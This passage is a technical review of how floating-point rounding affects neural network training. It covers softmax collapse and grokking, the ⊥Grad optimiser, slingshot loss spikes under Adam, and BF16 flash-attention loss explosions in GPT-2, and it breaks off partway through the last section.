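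Higher precision only postpones collapse, and it was not enough for the MLP trained on 40% of the pairs, which stayed near chance accuracy even with an FP64 softmax.

Learning seems to stop because the correct class's gradient is missing. The researchers tested this by removing that gradient, from epoch 6,000 onwards, in a model that was on its way to generalising. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had in the collapsed runs. However, the intervention was cruder than real collapse because it multiplied the correct class's logit by zero, which also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes.

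StableMax, a replacement for softmax, produced grokking on the same 40% of pairs without weight decay. It also worked on a parity task and on a set of 200 handwritten digits. The weight norm, the overall size of the weights, rose substantially in these runs, so grokking does not require it to fall. But StableMax changes more than the rounding. Its gradient shrinks much more slowly as the margin grows, which could help a network keep learning even in exact arithmetic. The comparison between FP32 and FP64 is better evidence about rounding because the loss function stays the same.

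Gradient descent with steps rescaled by the size of the gradient also stopped generalising at collapse, so the pattern is not specific to Adam. But Adam adds a numerical problem of its own. In some runs, the gradients became so small that the constant ε dominated the denominator of the update, and learning stopped before any collapse. A smaller ε let learning continue.

### An optimiser that removes the delay

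Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad to remove the part of each update that points along the current weights, which enlarges the logits without changing any answers. If g is the gradient of the loss and θ is the vector of all the weights, the rule is

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] θ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g⊥

For weights θ = (3, 4) and gradient g = (−1, −2), θ · g is −11 and θ · θ is 25. The part of the gradient along the weights is therefore −0.44 × (3, 4), or (−1.32, −1.76), and the remainder is (0.32, −0.24). An ordinary step would lengthen the weight vector, while a small step against the remainder turns it and barely changes its length. If the remainder is not zero, a small enough step against it still lowers the loss.

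With this change, networks generalised without the long overfitting phase. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. An MLP learning addition reached full training and test accuracy at nearly the same time, and did so sooner than with the best weight decay setting the researchers found.

StableMax prevented collapse, but the networks still generalised late. ⊥Grad prevented most of the growth along the weights, and the delay disappeared. Together, these results suggest that the growth causes the delay and that rounding matters only later, if the growth goes far enough to trigger collapse.

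Weight decay also opposes the growth, but at first, enlarging the weights lowers the loss by more than it raises the decay penalty. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is why weight decay leads to generalisation only after a delay. The delay also depends on how easy the data is to memorise. When they replaced the usual input, which has a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, with random 14-bit codes, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation.

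The optimiser's benefit may not extend far beyond such tasks. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) tested ⊥Grad on handwritten digits with some wrong labels. ⊥Grad altered memorisation on small training sets, where the gradient had a sizeable component along the weights. That component was close to zero on the full set, where ⊥Grad had a weaker or different effect and the weights even ended up larger.

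### The same loss without the rounding error

Barron and colleagues' corrected cross-entropy allows a cleaner test than StableMax because it is mathematically identical to the standard loss. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 961 pairs in addition modulo 31, for 10,000 passes through the data. Unlike Prieto and colleagues, they used strong weight decay (λ = 1). They varied the loss, the number format used to compute it, and Adam's ε. The table gives the average test accuracy over three to five runs.

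| Loss | Format | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | BF16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Standard | FP32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard | FP64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Corrected | BF16 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Corrected | FP32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Corrected | FP64 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| StableMax | FP32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| StableMax | FP64 | 97.4% | 96.7% | 95.6% |

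In FP32 with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the standard loss reached 94.3% and the corrected loss 100%. The 94.3% has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The full table is more convincing, because the corrected loss never fell below 98.9%, while the standard loss never reached 97% in BF16 or FP32. In FP64 the standard loss did well until ε was 10⁻¹⁶, the only setting in which the predicted margin exceeds the FP64 threshold.

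StableMax scored lower than the corrected loss throughout. Using FP64 did not consistently improve StableMax's scores, so the gap probably comes from the change of loss function.

With weight decay, rounding made generalisation slower and less complete but did not prevent it. Even in BF16, the format with the lowest threshold, networks trained with the standard loss reached more than 93% accuracy. Weight decay can shrink the logits until some examples fall back below the threshold and regain their gradients. With the corrected loss in FP32, the networks still grokked, but sooner in all five runs.

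The damage was greater without weight decay. On a² + b² modulo 97, two-layer MLPs trained with the standard and corrected losses had nearly the same test accuracy until about step 1,250, when it was 61%. The margin then reached the FP32 threshold. Accuracy fell to 23% during a loss spike with the standard loss, but rose to 85% with the corrected loss. On a³ + b modulo 97, accuracy with the standard loss fell in the same way, from 60% to 21%. These runs set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the usual value, so its steps stayed large even when gradients were tiny.

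### A jump that FP64 did not reproduce

Rounding may also cause grokking that would otherwise happen much later or not at all. The evidence is a single setting in an experiment from *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026). The experiment trained MLPs on modular addition, rescaling all the weights after each step to hold their norm at a chosen multiple of the norm at which an unconstrained network had grokked. Higher norms led to later grokking.

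Truong repeated the two highest-norm settings for addition modulo 59 in FP64. At 1.15 times the reference norm, no examples collapsed in either format, and the typical network grokked after 12,750 steps in FP32 and 12,160 in FP64. At 1.25 times the reference norm, 31% of the training examples collapsed in FP32, and the network grokked at about 25,400 steps. The FP64 network had not grokked when the run ended at 60,000 steps.

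Truong concludes that collapse accelerated a spurious transition in FP32, and leaves that setting out of the main analysis. The trend at lower norms gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. Grokking time grew exponentially with the norm there, and extending the fitted curve to the highest norm predicts grokking at about 27,000 steps. That is close to the FP32 result, so the FP64 run departs from the trend, although the curve may not hold at so high a norm. The two formats gave very different results, but only at one artificially high norm and for one modulus.

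### Why the delay does not need rounding

Rounding explains why some runs never generalise and others generalise poorly, but not why generalisation is delayed, since the delay also occurs when no examples have collapsed. At 1.15 times the reference norm, Truong's networks had fitted the training pairs by about step 175 but needed more than 12,000 steps to generalise, in both FP32 and FP64. The transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* also generalised late, and according to Barron and colleagues, that work computed its loss in FP64.

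In the main experiment, Truong investigated why a larger weight norm lengthens the delay. Enlarging the weights also enlarges the logits, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Truong separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss, which changes the size of the logits without changing the weight norm.

For addition modulo 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the grokking time from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at that higher norm reduced it to 3,450. The time needed to fit the training data barely changed. When the temperature restored the logits to their original size, 83% of the extra delay disappeared for modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97. Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature for each modulus, logit size alone accounted for about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time.

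Large logits can slow learning even without rounding, because each fitted example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Softmax collapse is the extreme case of this slowdown. The experiment establishes this only for small networks trained on modular addition. A transformer showed the same trend, but its logits varied too erratically for a comparable estimate.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give an explanation that does not depend on softmax at all. A network in the lazy regime behaves almost like a linear model built on its random initial features:

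f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the vector of initial weights. The network can first fit the training data by combining its existing features, but if those features suit the task poorly, it will do badly on new inputs. Later it changes the features and finds a solution that generalises. For this delay to occur, the training set must be large enough for the rule to be learnable, but not so large that training and test performance improve together.

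Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. A large α makes training lazier and prolongs the delay, while a small one can remove it. They showed this for a two-layer network that learned a quadratic function and for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW. Multiplying the output by a small α is much the same as dividing it by a high temperature, so Truong's results also fit this account.

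Their simplest cases also show that grokking does not require softmax collapse. Two-layer networks grokked on modular addition and on the quadratic function when trained with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and squared error, a loss that has no softmax. The weight norm rose during training, which is also a problem for theories that require it to fall.

Prieto and colleagues reply that the lazy regime explains only part of the problem. In their tests, changing α altered the delay before generalisation in networks that would have generalised anyway, but no value of α made a network grok when it was trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation. They attribute those failures to softmax collapse. They also found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to grok under squared error without regularisation. Softmax collapse cannot explain those failures, so they must have another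 cause.

A rival account, circuit efficiency, gives weight decay the central role. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network can solve the task with two kinds of internal mechanism, or circuit. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly. The other computes the answer by a general rule and forms more slowly, but it is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits from a smaller weight norm. Once both exist, weight decay shifts the network towards the efficient circuit, and test accuracy rises.

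A memorising circuit must store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general rule does not have this cost. There should therefore be a critical training-set size at which the two are equally efficient, and this led Varma and colleagues to two predictions:

- A network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a small enough subset of the data. In the experiments, test accuracy fell sharply below a certain size, and that size hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay.
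- Near the critical size, a network might generalise late but only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way.

An account based only on rounding would not predict these results. The theory's main weakness is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theory incomplete, and they suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits.

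Rounding could fit into the theory by stopping a network from becoming more efficient. For networks whose logits scale with a power of the weights, earlier mathematical work shows that gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the weight norm after the network has fitted the training data. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The increase depends on the small gradients that remain late in training, and Prieto and colleagues argue that collapse cuts it short. If so, weight decay would help both by favouring the efficient circuit and by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue.

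The role of the weight norm is still unclear. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that fits the data, followed by a slow phase that reduces the norm, without relying on rounding. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed, but with an unclear causal direction. The runs in which networks grokked while their norm rose suggest that a falling norm can lead to generalisation but is not required for it.

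Rounding may sometimes lengthen a delay that has another cause. Prieto and colleagues repeated an experiment on handwritten digits in which the initial weights were 100 times their normal size. Almost every training example collapsed from the start. Without weight decay, the network stopped improving, but with it the weights shrank, fewer examples collapsed and test accuracy then jumped. Part of the delay was probably the time weight decay took to shrink the logits enough for FP32 to represent the probabilities accurately.

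### Small rounding differences and individual runs

Ordinary rounding error can decide whether a particular run groks, even when the run is nowhere near collapse. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained 300 pairs of 11,856-parameter transformers on addition modulo 10. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights, training examples and batch order, but one used one processor thread and the other used four. This changed only the order in which the program added numbers, and so how the sums were rounded. In 49 pairs, one run reached 70% test accuracy and the other did not.

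The changes went in both directions, so the overall rate changed little, with 74 runs grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the total numbers that grokked were 86 and 85. Softmax collapse has a consistent effect on the gradient, whereas these differences acted more like a change of random seed. In Ootani's early results, the GPU had seemed to reduce the grokking rate from 95% to 45%, but the effect disappeared with more seeds. Comparisons of number formats based on a few runs could mislead in the same way.

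Other grokking experiments are much less sensitive. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated 235 modular division runs on a different model of GPU, and 234 gave the same outcome. Those transformers used a weight decay of 1.0, compared with 0.01 and 0.1 in Ootani's paired tests. Stronger weight decay may have made their outcomes more predictable, but the tasks and models also differed.

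## Periodic loss spikes after the training data has been learned

Small networks trained with Adam and no weight decay often become unstable long after they have fitted their training data. The training loss stays close to zero for a long time, jumps to about the level of random guessing, falls back, and later jumps again. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) named this cycle the slingshot in *The Slingshot Mechanism* and suspected that an instability in the optimiser caused it. Later experiments trace most of these spikes to rounding in the loss calculation.

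### The slingshot cycle

The main example was a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters, trained on division modulo a prime number. It fitted the training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. During this time the network repeatedly went through the same sequence:

1. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly. The loss stays low, and the network's features, the internal values that its layers compute from an input, hardly change.
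2. The network suddenly misclassifies some training examples, and the loss spikes.
3. The norm levels off, while the loss fluctuates and the features change quickly.
4. The loss settles near zero, and the norm starts to grow again.

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in transformers, convolutional networks, fully connected networks and even deep linear models, trained on arithmetic, photographs and synthetic data. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide each step by a running average of the gradient's size, but not with gradient descent, with or without momentum.

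The researchers proposed that the spikes occur because the weights grow until the loss surface curves too sharply for the optimiser's steps. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η converges if the curvature is below 2/η in every direction. For a simplified version of Adam, with steps of η g / (|g| + ε), the researchers could guarantee convergence only for curvature below 2ε/η. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 2,000 for gradient descent and 0.00002 for the simplified Adam.

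Two observations fitted this account. The curvature along the update direction peaked whenever the norm stopped growing. Raising ε, which relaxes the limit, made slingshots rarer, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ they disappeared. But the researchers acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory, and Thilak et al. (2024) still called for a new theoretical analysis in the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect*.

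*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* provided an early clue that precision was involved. Its two-layer transformers often had slingshots, while many of its one-layer transformers had none. Lowering the precision of the loss calculation produced slingshots in a one-layer model too. The paper suggested that rounding many gradients to zero widens the differences in scale between gradients, which an adaptive optimiser handles badly.

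Prieto and colleagues later identified softmax collapse, in which the correct class's gradient rounds to zero. Liu and colleagues say that Prieto's group thought slingshots might be a way for training to avoid collapse, but they argue that collapse causes the slingshots.

### From an unbalanced gradient to growing features

The last layer computes the logit of class k as zₖ = Wₖ · h, where h is the layer's input feature vector and Wₖ is the weight vector for that class. The gradient for Wₖ is (pₖ − tₖ) h. In exact arithmetic, the differences pₖ − tₖ sum to zero over the classes, so gradient descent never changes W_G, the average of the weight vectors.

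Collapse breaks this balance. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, FP32 gives gradients of 0, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so each step shifts the average of the three weight vectors by −1.0 × 10⁻⁸ × η h.

Let r be the total probability of the wrong classes, K the number of classes and μ_G the mean feature vector. If every example has collapsed, the average weight vector changes by

ΔW_G = −(η r / K) μ_G

ReLU features are never negative, so their mean is not zero and the drift keeps the same general direction.

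The features drift as well. The gradient for h is the sum of (pₖ − tₖ) Wₖ over the classes, and each Wₖ consists of W_G plus a part specific to the class. In exact arithmetic the W_G parts cancel. After collapse, r W_G remains, which moves the mean feature by

Δμ_G = −η r W_G

Each vector now pushes the other in the opposite direction, in proportion to its own length. They grow by a factor of 1 + η r / √K per step and come to point in exactly opposite directions. Liu and colleagues call this *numerical feature inflation*. In their experiments, the mean feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors approached −1.

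The derivation uses plain gradient descent. With ten classes, r = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, the vectors would take about 73 billion steps to double in length. Adam speeds this up because its denominator, √v + ε, is close to ε when gradients are tiny. The effective learning rate then approaches η/ε, or 10⁵, and the vectors would double in about 730 steps.

Inflation alone does not change the network's answers, because it adds the same large negative number, W_G · μ_G, to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. But examples closer to the decision boundary have a larger r, so their features move faster. The spread within a class eventually becomes comparable to the distance between classes, and the margins of some examples shrink until they fall below the precision threshold and their missing gradients return.

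The proof of exponential growth relies on strong assumptions: balanced classes, features that have almost converged to one point per class, and earlier layers flexible enough to move the features freely. Liu and colleagues note that the last assumption may fail in shallow networks. That could explain why one-layer transformers rarely have slingshots. The final step, from inflation to shrinking margins, is plausible but unproven.

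### How a returning gradient becomes a large step

When an example's margin falls below the threshold, the softmax denominator jumps from 1 to the next FP32 value, 1 + 2⁻²³, so the size of the correct class's gradient jumps from 0 to about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. This gradient is tiny, but Adam divides its steps by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which were far smaller, so the update can be large.

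Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting step with a model of a single weight. Before the spike, the average gradient was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam's two averages become

mₜ = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√vₜ = √[0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²] ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

With a learning rate of 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is

10⁻³ × (1.46 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

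This result requires adding ε outside the square root, as standard Adam does. The formula printed in the paper puts ε inside, which would give a step of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The measured updates agreed with the estimate. At the spike, the updates in the last layer clustered tightly around +4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴, whereas their average size before the spike was about 10⁻⁵. Because so many weights moved this far at once, the network's predictions became almost random. The same calculation gives steps of about 10⁻³ for β₂ = 0.999 and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for β₂ = 0.9, and the measured spikes were consistent with both values.

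The one-weight model is less accurate about the size of the step just before the spike. Even a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would produce a step of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 20 times the measured average. The model leaves out variation among weights and repeated changes in the gradients' signs, either of which could make the real steps smaller.

If the spikes depend on step size, gradient descent should also produce them at a high enough learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing Adam with gradient descent as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero. They set the learning rate to 10⁵, the maximum effective rate under Adam. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as in the Adam run, but gradient descent never recovered. Adam recovers because the large gradients after a spike raise v, which shortens its steps again. The network then fits the data again, and the cycle can restart.

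### Experiments that remove the spikes

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. In most of these experiments, the rest of the network stayed in FP32.

| Change | Effect on slingshots |
|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in FP64 | None occur |
| Subtract the average from the logit gradients (zero-sum projection) | None occur |
| Raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer occur |
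| Raise ε to 10⁻⁵ | None occur |
| Batch normalisation directly before the last layer | None occur |
| Batch normalisation only within the convolutional layers | They still occur |
| Layer normalisation directly before the last layer | They start sooner |

Under both explanations, a larger ε should lead to fewer spikes, so varying ε cannot show which is correct. A larger ε raises the stability limit 2ε/η in the curvature explanation and lowers the maximum effective learning rate η/ε in the rounding explanation.

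The FP64 result does distinguish them, because more precision in the loss barely changes the true curvature, so an instability caused by curvature alone should persist in FP64. A network with hidden layers only 20 units wide showed both kinds of instability. Its loss spiked early and late in training in FP32, but only early in FP64. Liu and colleagues attribute the early spikes to the *edge of stability*, a regime in which training raises the curvature to the optimiser's stability limit and the curvature then oscillates around it.

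They also prove that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as a network's predictions approach certainty. This is weaker evidence against the curvature account than it seems, because Adam's stability depends on the curvature divided by (√v + ε), and √v shrinks along with the gradients. Thilak and colleagues measured a peak in curvature during slingshots, possibly because the spike itself moves the network to a steeper part of the loss surface.

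Zero-sum projection restores the balance between classes but recovers little of the correct class's missing gradient. The spikes still disappeared, which suggests that the imbalance causes them when there is no weight decay.

The results for normalisation fit the same explanation. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean over a batch of examples, so it removes μ_G if it comes directly before the last layer. When it is used inside the convolutional layers, a later ReLU makes the features non-negative again and brings the mean back. This would explain why Thilak and colleagues still saw slingshots in a network with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation treats each example separately, so it leaves the shared direction in place. It also limits the length of the feature vectors, so a small change in angle can push a margin below the threshold.

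Slingshots occurred reliably in most architectures. Liu and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, using five random seeds for each: a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalisation. All 20 runs had spikes. ResNet18, a convolutional network with skip connections, had none.

The researchers explain the exception by arguing that r kept falling too quickly in ResNet18. Inflation grows exponentially only if r stays nearly constant, and it grows polynomially if r falls in proportion to 1/t. The measurements support this explanation, since r fell slowly or stalled before a spike in the other networks but kept dropping in ResNet18. However, the researchers seem to have reached the explanation after seeing the exception, so it deserves less weight than the results of the interventions.

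When each batch contained every training image, the spikes occurred on subsets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 images and on the full set of 50,000. Smaller learning rates made the spikes more likely, although the usual advice is to lower the learning rate when training is unstable.

### Why the default settings reach the threshold

Barron and colleagues found that slingshots can occur without feature inflation in networks with strong weight decay. Once all the examples in a batch have collapsed, the gradients nearly vanish and v decays towards zero. Meanwhile, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which also shrinks the logits. Eventually a few margins fall below the threshold, the gradients return, and Adam takes an oversized step.

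Adam's default settings allow this because they put the equilibrium margin, ln(1/ε), at 18.4. That is just above the FP32 threshold of 16.6, so the standard loss collapses before the margin can settle. The equilibrium does not depend on the learning rate, β₁ or β₂, and it is the same for RMSProp. When ε is 10⁻⁷ or more, the equilibrium is below the threshold, and Barron and colleagues report that training settles without spikes.

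They also tested the corrected loss with ε = 0. Adam's average of squared gradients would have underflowed in FP32 at a margin of about 38, so they used LaProp, a related optimiser, and stored the square root of this average, √v, directly. The margin grew to about 81, where the gradients themselves underflowed. The equilibrium exists only with weight decay. Liu and colleagues used none, which may be why they still saw spikes at ε = 10⁻⁶.

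The corrected loss also provides the most direct evidence that rounding causes slingshots. It eliminated the spikes both with and without weight decay, and unlike a larger ε or batch normalisation, it changes only the rounding error.

### Whether the spikes improve generalisation

Slingshots often coincide with better test accuracy. On modular division, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy jump at each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Thilak and colleagues reported that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively alongside slingshots. With ε at 10⁻⁵, their network had no slingshots and did not generalise within 500,000 steps. But a large ε also shrinks Adam's updates when gradients are small, which could have slowed generalisation directly.

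Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. They usually reached their best test accuracy after the first slingshot, though with some settings they reached it earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current low-loss region, and that training then resumes elsewhere, perhaps in a flatter region that generalises better.

But networks can generalise without slingshots. Many of the one-layer transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* grokked with weight decay and no slingshots. Thilak and colleagues found that networks trained on modular division with weight decay reached comparable accuracy much sooner, and that training was stable. Rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to unit length had the same effect. They concluded that limiting weight growth may be what matters, and that slingshots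 are an inefficient way to do it.

In other settings, spikes are harmful. When Barron and colleagues trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With weight decay, spikes slowed grokking on addition modulo 31.

Barron and colleagues propose that whether a spike helps or harms training depends on what controls the weight norm. If a network applies layer normalisation before its last layer, enlarging the earlier weights leaves the logits unchanged but makes each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges those weights and so effectively lowers the learning rate, which can help. If weight decay already controls the norm, the spike only disrupts learning. Without layer normalisation or weight decay, a spike can be destructive.

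This explanation doesn't cover every case. Liu and colleagues switched layer normalisation off in their main transformer experiments on modular division, and they still saw accuracy rise at each spike.

A spike may also help simply by undoing some of the damage from collapse. It pushes examples back below the threshold, where the correct class regains its gradient. Zero-sum projection offers a way to check this, because it removes the spikes without fully restoring the gradient. Barron and colleagues compared it with the standard and corrected losses on addition modulo 31, all in FP32 and with weight decay:

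| Loss | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard with zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| Corrected | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

At the usual ε, projection did slightly better than the standard loss. At the two smaller values, its accuracy fell below 50%. The correct class received only 1/31 of its true gradient, and the margin stalled at 18.9, above the threshold. Under the standard loss, the final margins were 15.1 and 12.7, so many examples were probably back below the threshold with their gradients intact. In this task, keeping the gradient accurate worked best, followed by training with spikes, and leaving the examples in collapse was much worse than either.

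### Spikes that have other causes

Late loss spikes can have causes other than rounding. Liu and colleagues confirmed that label smoothing, which prevents collapse, removed the slingshots, but new spikes appeared that did not depend on precision.

They trace these spikes to the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. With ordinary targets, this curvature vanishes as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Label smoothing makes the probabilities settle at intermediate values, so the curvature doesn't vanish. For ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class's probability approaches 0.9, and the sum of the curvatures across the logits approaches 0.19 instead of 0. The network can therefore reach the edge of stability late in training.

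Adam can also produce spikes without rounding error, and Liu and colleagues summarise two explanations. In 2023, Igor Molybog and colleagues attributed spikes in large-scale training to gradients that become correlated over time. Adam's updates then cluster around two values, and an unusual batch of data can set off a chain reaction. In 2025, Zhiwei Bai and colleagues showed that a long period of small gradients lets v decay, which can raise the effective learning rate by a factor of up to about 10⁵. The next sizeable gradient then causes a very large update.

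The second account is almost the same as the final stage of a slingshot. Either softmax collapse or a flat region of the loss surface can create a quiet period followed by a sudden gradient. Liu and colleagues object that such analyses usually assume squared error, whose curvature does not vanish as the loss approaches zero. They argue that for cross-entropy, something else must bring the gradient back, and that rounding can do so. The clustered updates they measured at ±4 × 10⁻⁴ also resemble the two-peaked distribution in the 2023 account, so that pattern alone does not establish the cause.

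Small networks trained with hinge loss on a parity task also have slingshots. Hinge loss is exactly zero, even in exact arithmetic, once every example is classified correctly by a fixed margin. The gradient is then zero for every class, so there is no imbalance to inflate the features. With AdamW, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until some examples fall inside the margin again. By then v has decayed, so the returning gradient causes a large step. Barron and colleagues describe a similar process for cross-entropy with weight decay.

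### Mini-batches and language models

Slingshots are rare in ordinary training. Weight decay often keeps the logits small enough to avoid collapse. A visible spike also requires almost all the examples to collapse at once so that Adam's averages can decay. Random variation between mini-batches makes this unlikely, except on very regular tasks such as modular arithmetic.

The drift can continue without a spike. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 with batches of 256 images, about half of the examples did not collapse. The gradients from these examples kept v from decaying, and no spike occurred, but the mean feature and the logits grew rapidly late in training. Subtracting W_G or applying batch normalisation before the last layer slowed this growth considerably.

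They expected the same in language models, whose logits can also grow abnormally during long runs. They tested this on their 110-million-parameter model, in which about 3% of the tokens in each step had collapsed. They trained it without weight decay on about 13 billion tokens. If rounding were driving the growth of the logits, computing the loss in FP64 should have reduced it, but the mean logit after 100,000 steps was 498 with an FP64 loss and 183 with an FP32 loss.

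Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven frequency of words. All classes were equally common in the image tasks, but a few tokens appear constantly in text, which gives the output layer a large average weight vector even without rounding. The features and this average vector then grow in the same direction and reinforce each other. Rounding pushes them in opposite directions, so it may partly restrain the growth. Removing the average vector stabilised the logits, which supports the idea that the vector is central to the growth but does not show that rounding restrained the growth in FP32.

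Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues had earlier reported that the average logit of small language models could drift rapidly towards minus infinity, as feature inflation would predict. Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce this drift with models of 19 million and 150 million parameters, but did not see it in either PyTorch or the public code on which the original work was based. In their own language models, the logits grew in the positive direction.

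## Loss explosions in low-precision pretraining

Language models rarely fit their pretraining data closely enough to produce slingshots, but rounding can still make training fail. For more than two years, people training the small language model GPT-2 in BF16 reported that the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. The failure occurred with flash attention, a fast, widely used way to compute attention layers. Using ordinary attention or FP32 prevented it but slowed training. Qiu and Yao traced the failure to rounding errors in a single intermediate result.

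### What flash attention saves and recomputes

An attention layer lets each token draw information from earlier ones. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and then calculates

S = α Q Kᵀ

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = P V

The scores S measure how well each query matches each key, and α is a constant. Each row of P contains the weights that one token gives to the others, and the output O is the weighted average of their values.

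For a text of 1,024 tokens, S and P have about a million entries each. Flash attention avoids storing them by computing them in small tiles. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum of exponentials for each row, and saves only the output and one summary number per row.

The backward pass recomputes P tile by tile. If dX stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to X, the gradient of the scores is

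dS = P ∘ (dP − δ), where dP = dO Vᵀ

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For each token, δ is the average of that token's row of dP, weighted by P. Subtracting it makes every row of dS sum to zero, just as the gradients of the softmax loss sum to zero over the classes. Flash attention computes δ from the saved output, which is mathematically equivalent and faster:

δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O)

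But any error in O now passes into δ and upsets the balance of the whole row.

### Narrowing down the failure

Qiu and Yao reproduced the explosion in a 12-layer GPT-2 trained with AdamW and no weight decay. They recorded the batches from a failing run and replayed them in the same order in later runs, so differences in the data could not affect the outcome. Then they changed one part of the computation at a time.

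| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the full matrices at once, without tiles | Still fails |
| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | Still fails |
| Use ordinary attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute δ from P and dP instead of O | Stable |
| Compute O in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute O in FP32 for only six of the layer's 12 attention heads | Stable |

An attention head is one of several parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. The researchers found the suspect layer and heads by looking for weight matrices with an abnormally large spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The experiments show that the failure depends on the BF16 error in O, and that correcting this error in half the heads of one layer is enough to prevent the failure.

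### Why the errors add up

Let hp and lp mark the high- and low-precision versions of a quantity. The error in the query gradient is

dQ_hp − dQ_lp = α diag(δ_lp − δ_hp) P K

The layer gets its queries by multiplying its input X by a weight matrix W. The error in the gradient of W is therefore a sum over the tokens T:

dW_hp − dW_lp = α Σ_T (δ_lp − δ_hp)[T] · (PK)[T]ᵀ X[T]

Each token contributes a matrix built from its input, X[T], and its attention-weighted average of the keys, (PK)[T]. The error in δ determines the size and sign of that contribution.

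A thousand errors of equal size typically add up to about 32 times a single error if their signs are random, but to 1,000 times if they all have the same sign and direction. The GPT-2 run was closer to the second case because the matrices from different tokens and training steps shared a strong common pattern, R, and the errors in δ had a positive sum over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao examined before the explosion. The weights therefore drifted along R. Their spectral norm grew, the activations (the layers' intermediate values) grew with it, and the loss exploded.

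### Where the bias comes from

Softmax first subtracts the largest score, so the highest-scoring token in each row gets a weight of exactly 1 before normalisation. In BF16, two scores can tie for the maximum, giving both tokens a weight of 1. The sum P V then contains both tokens' BF16 values at full size, along with many smaller terms.

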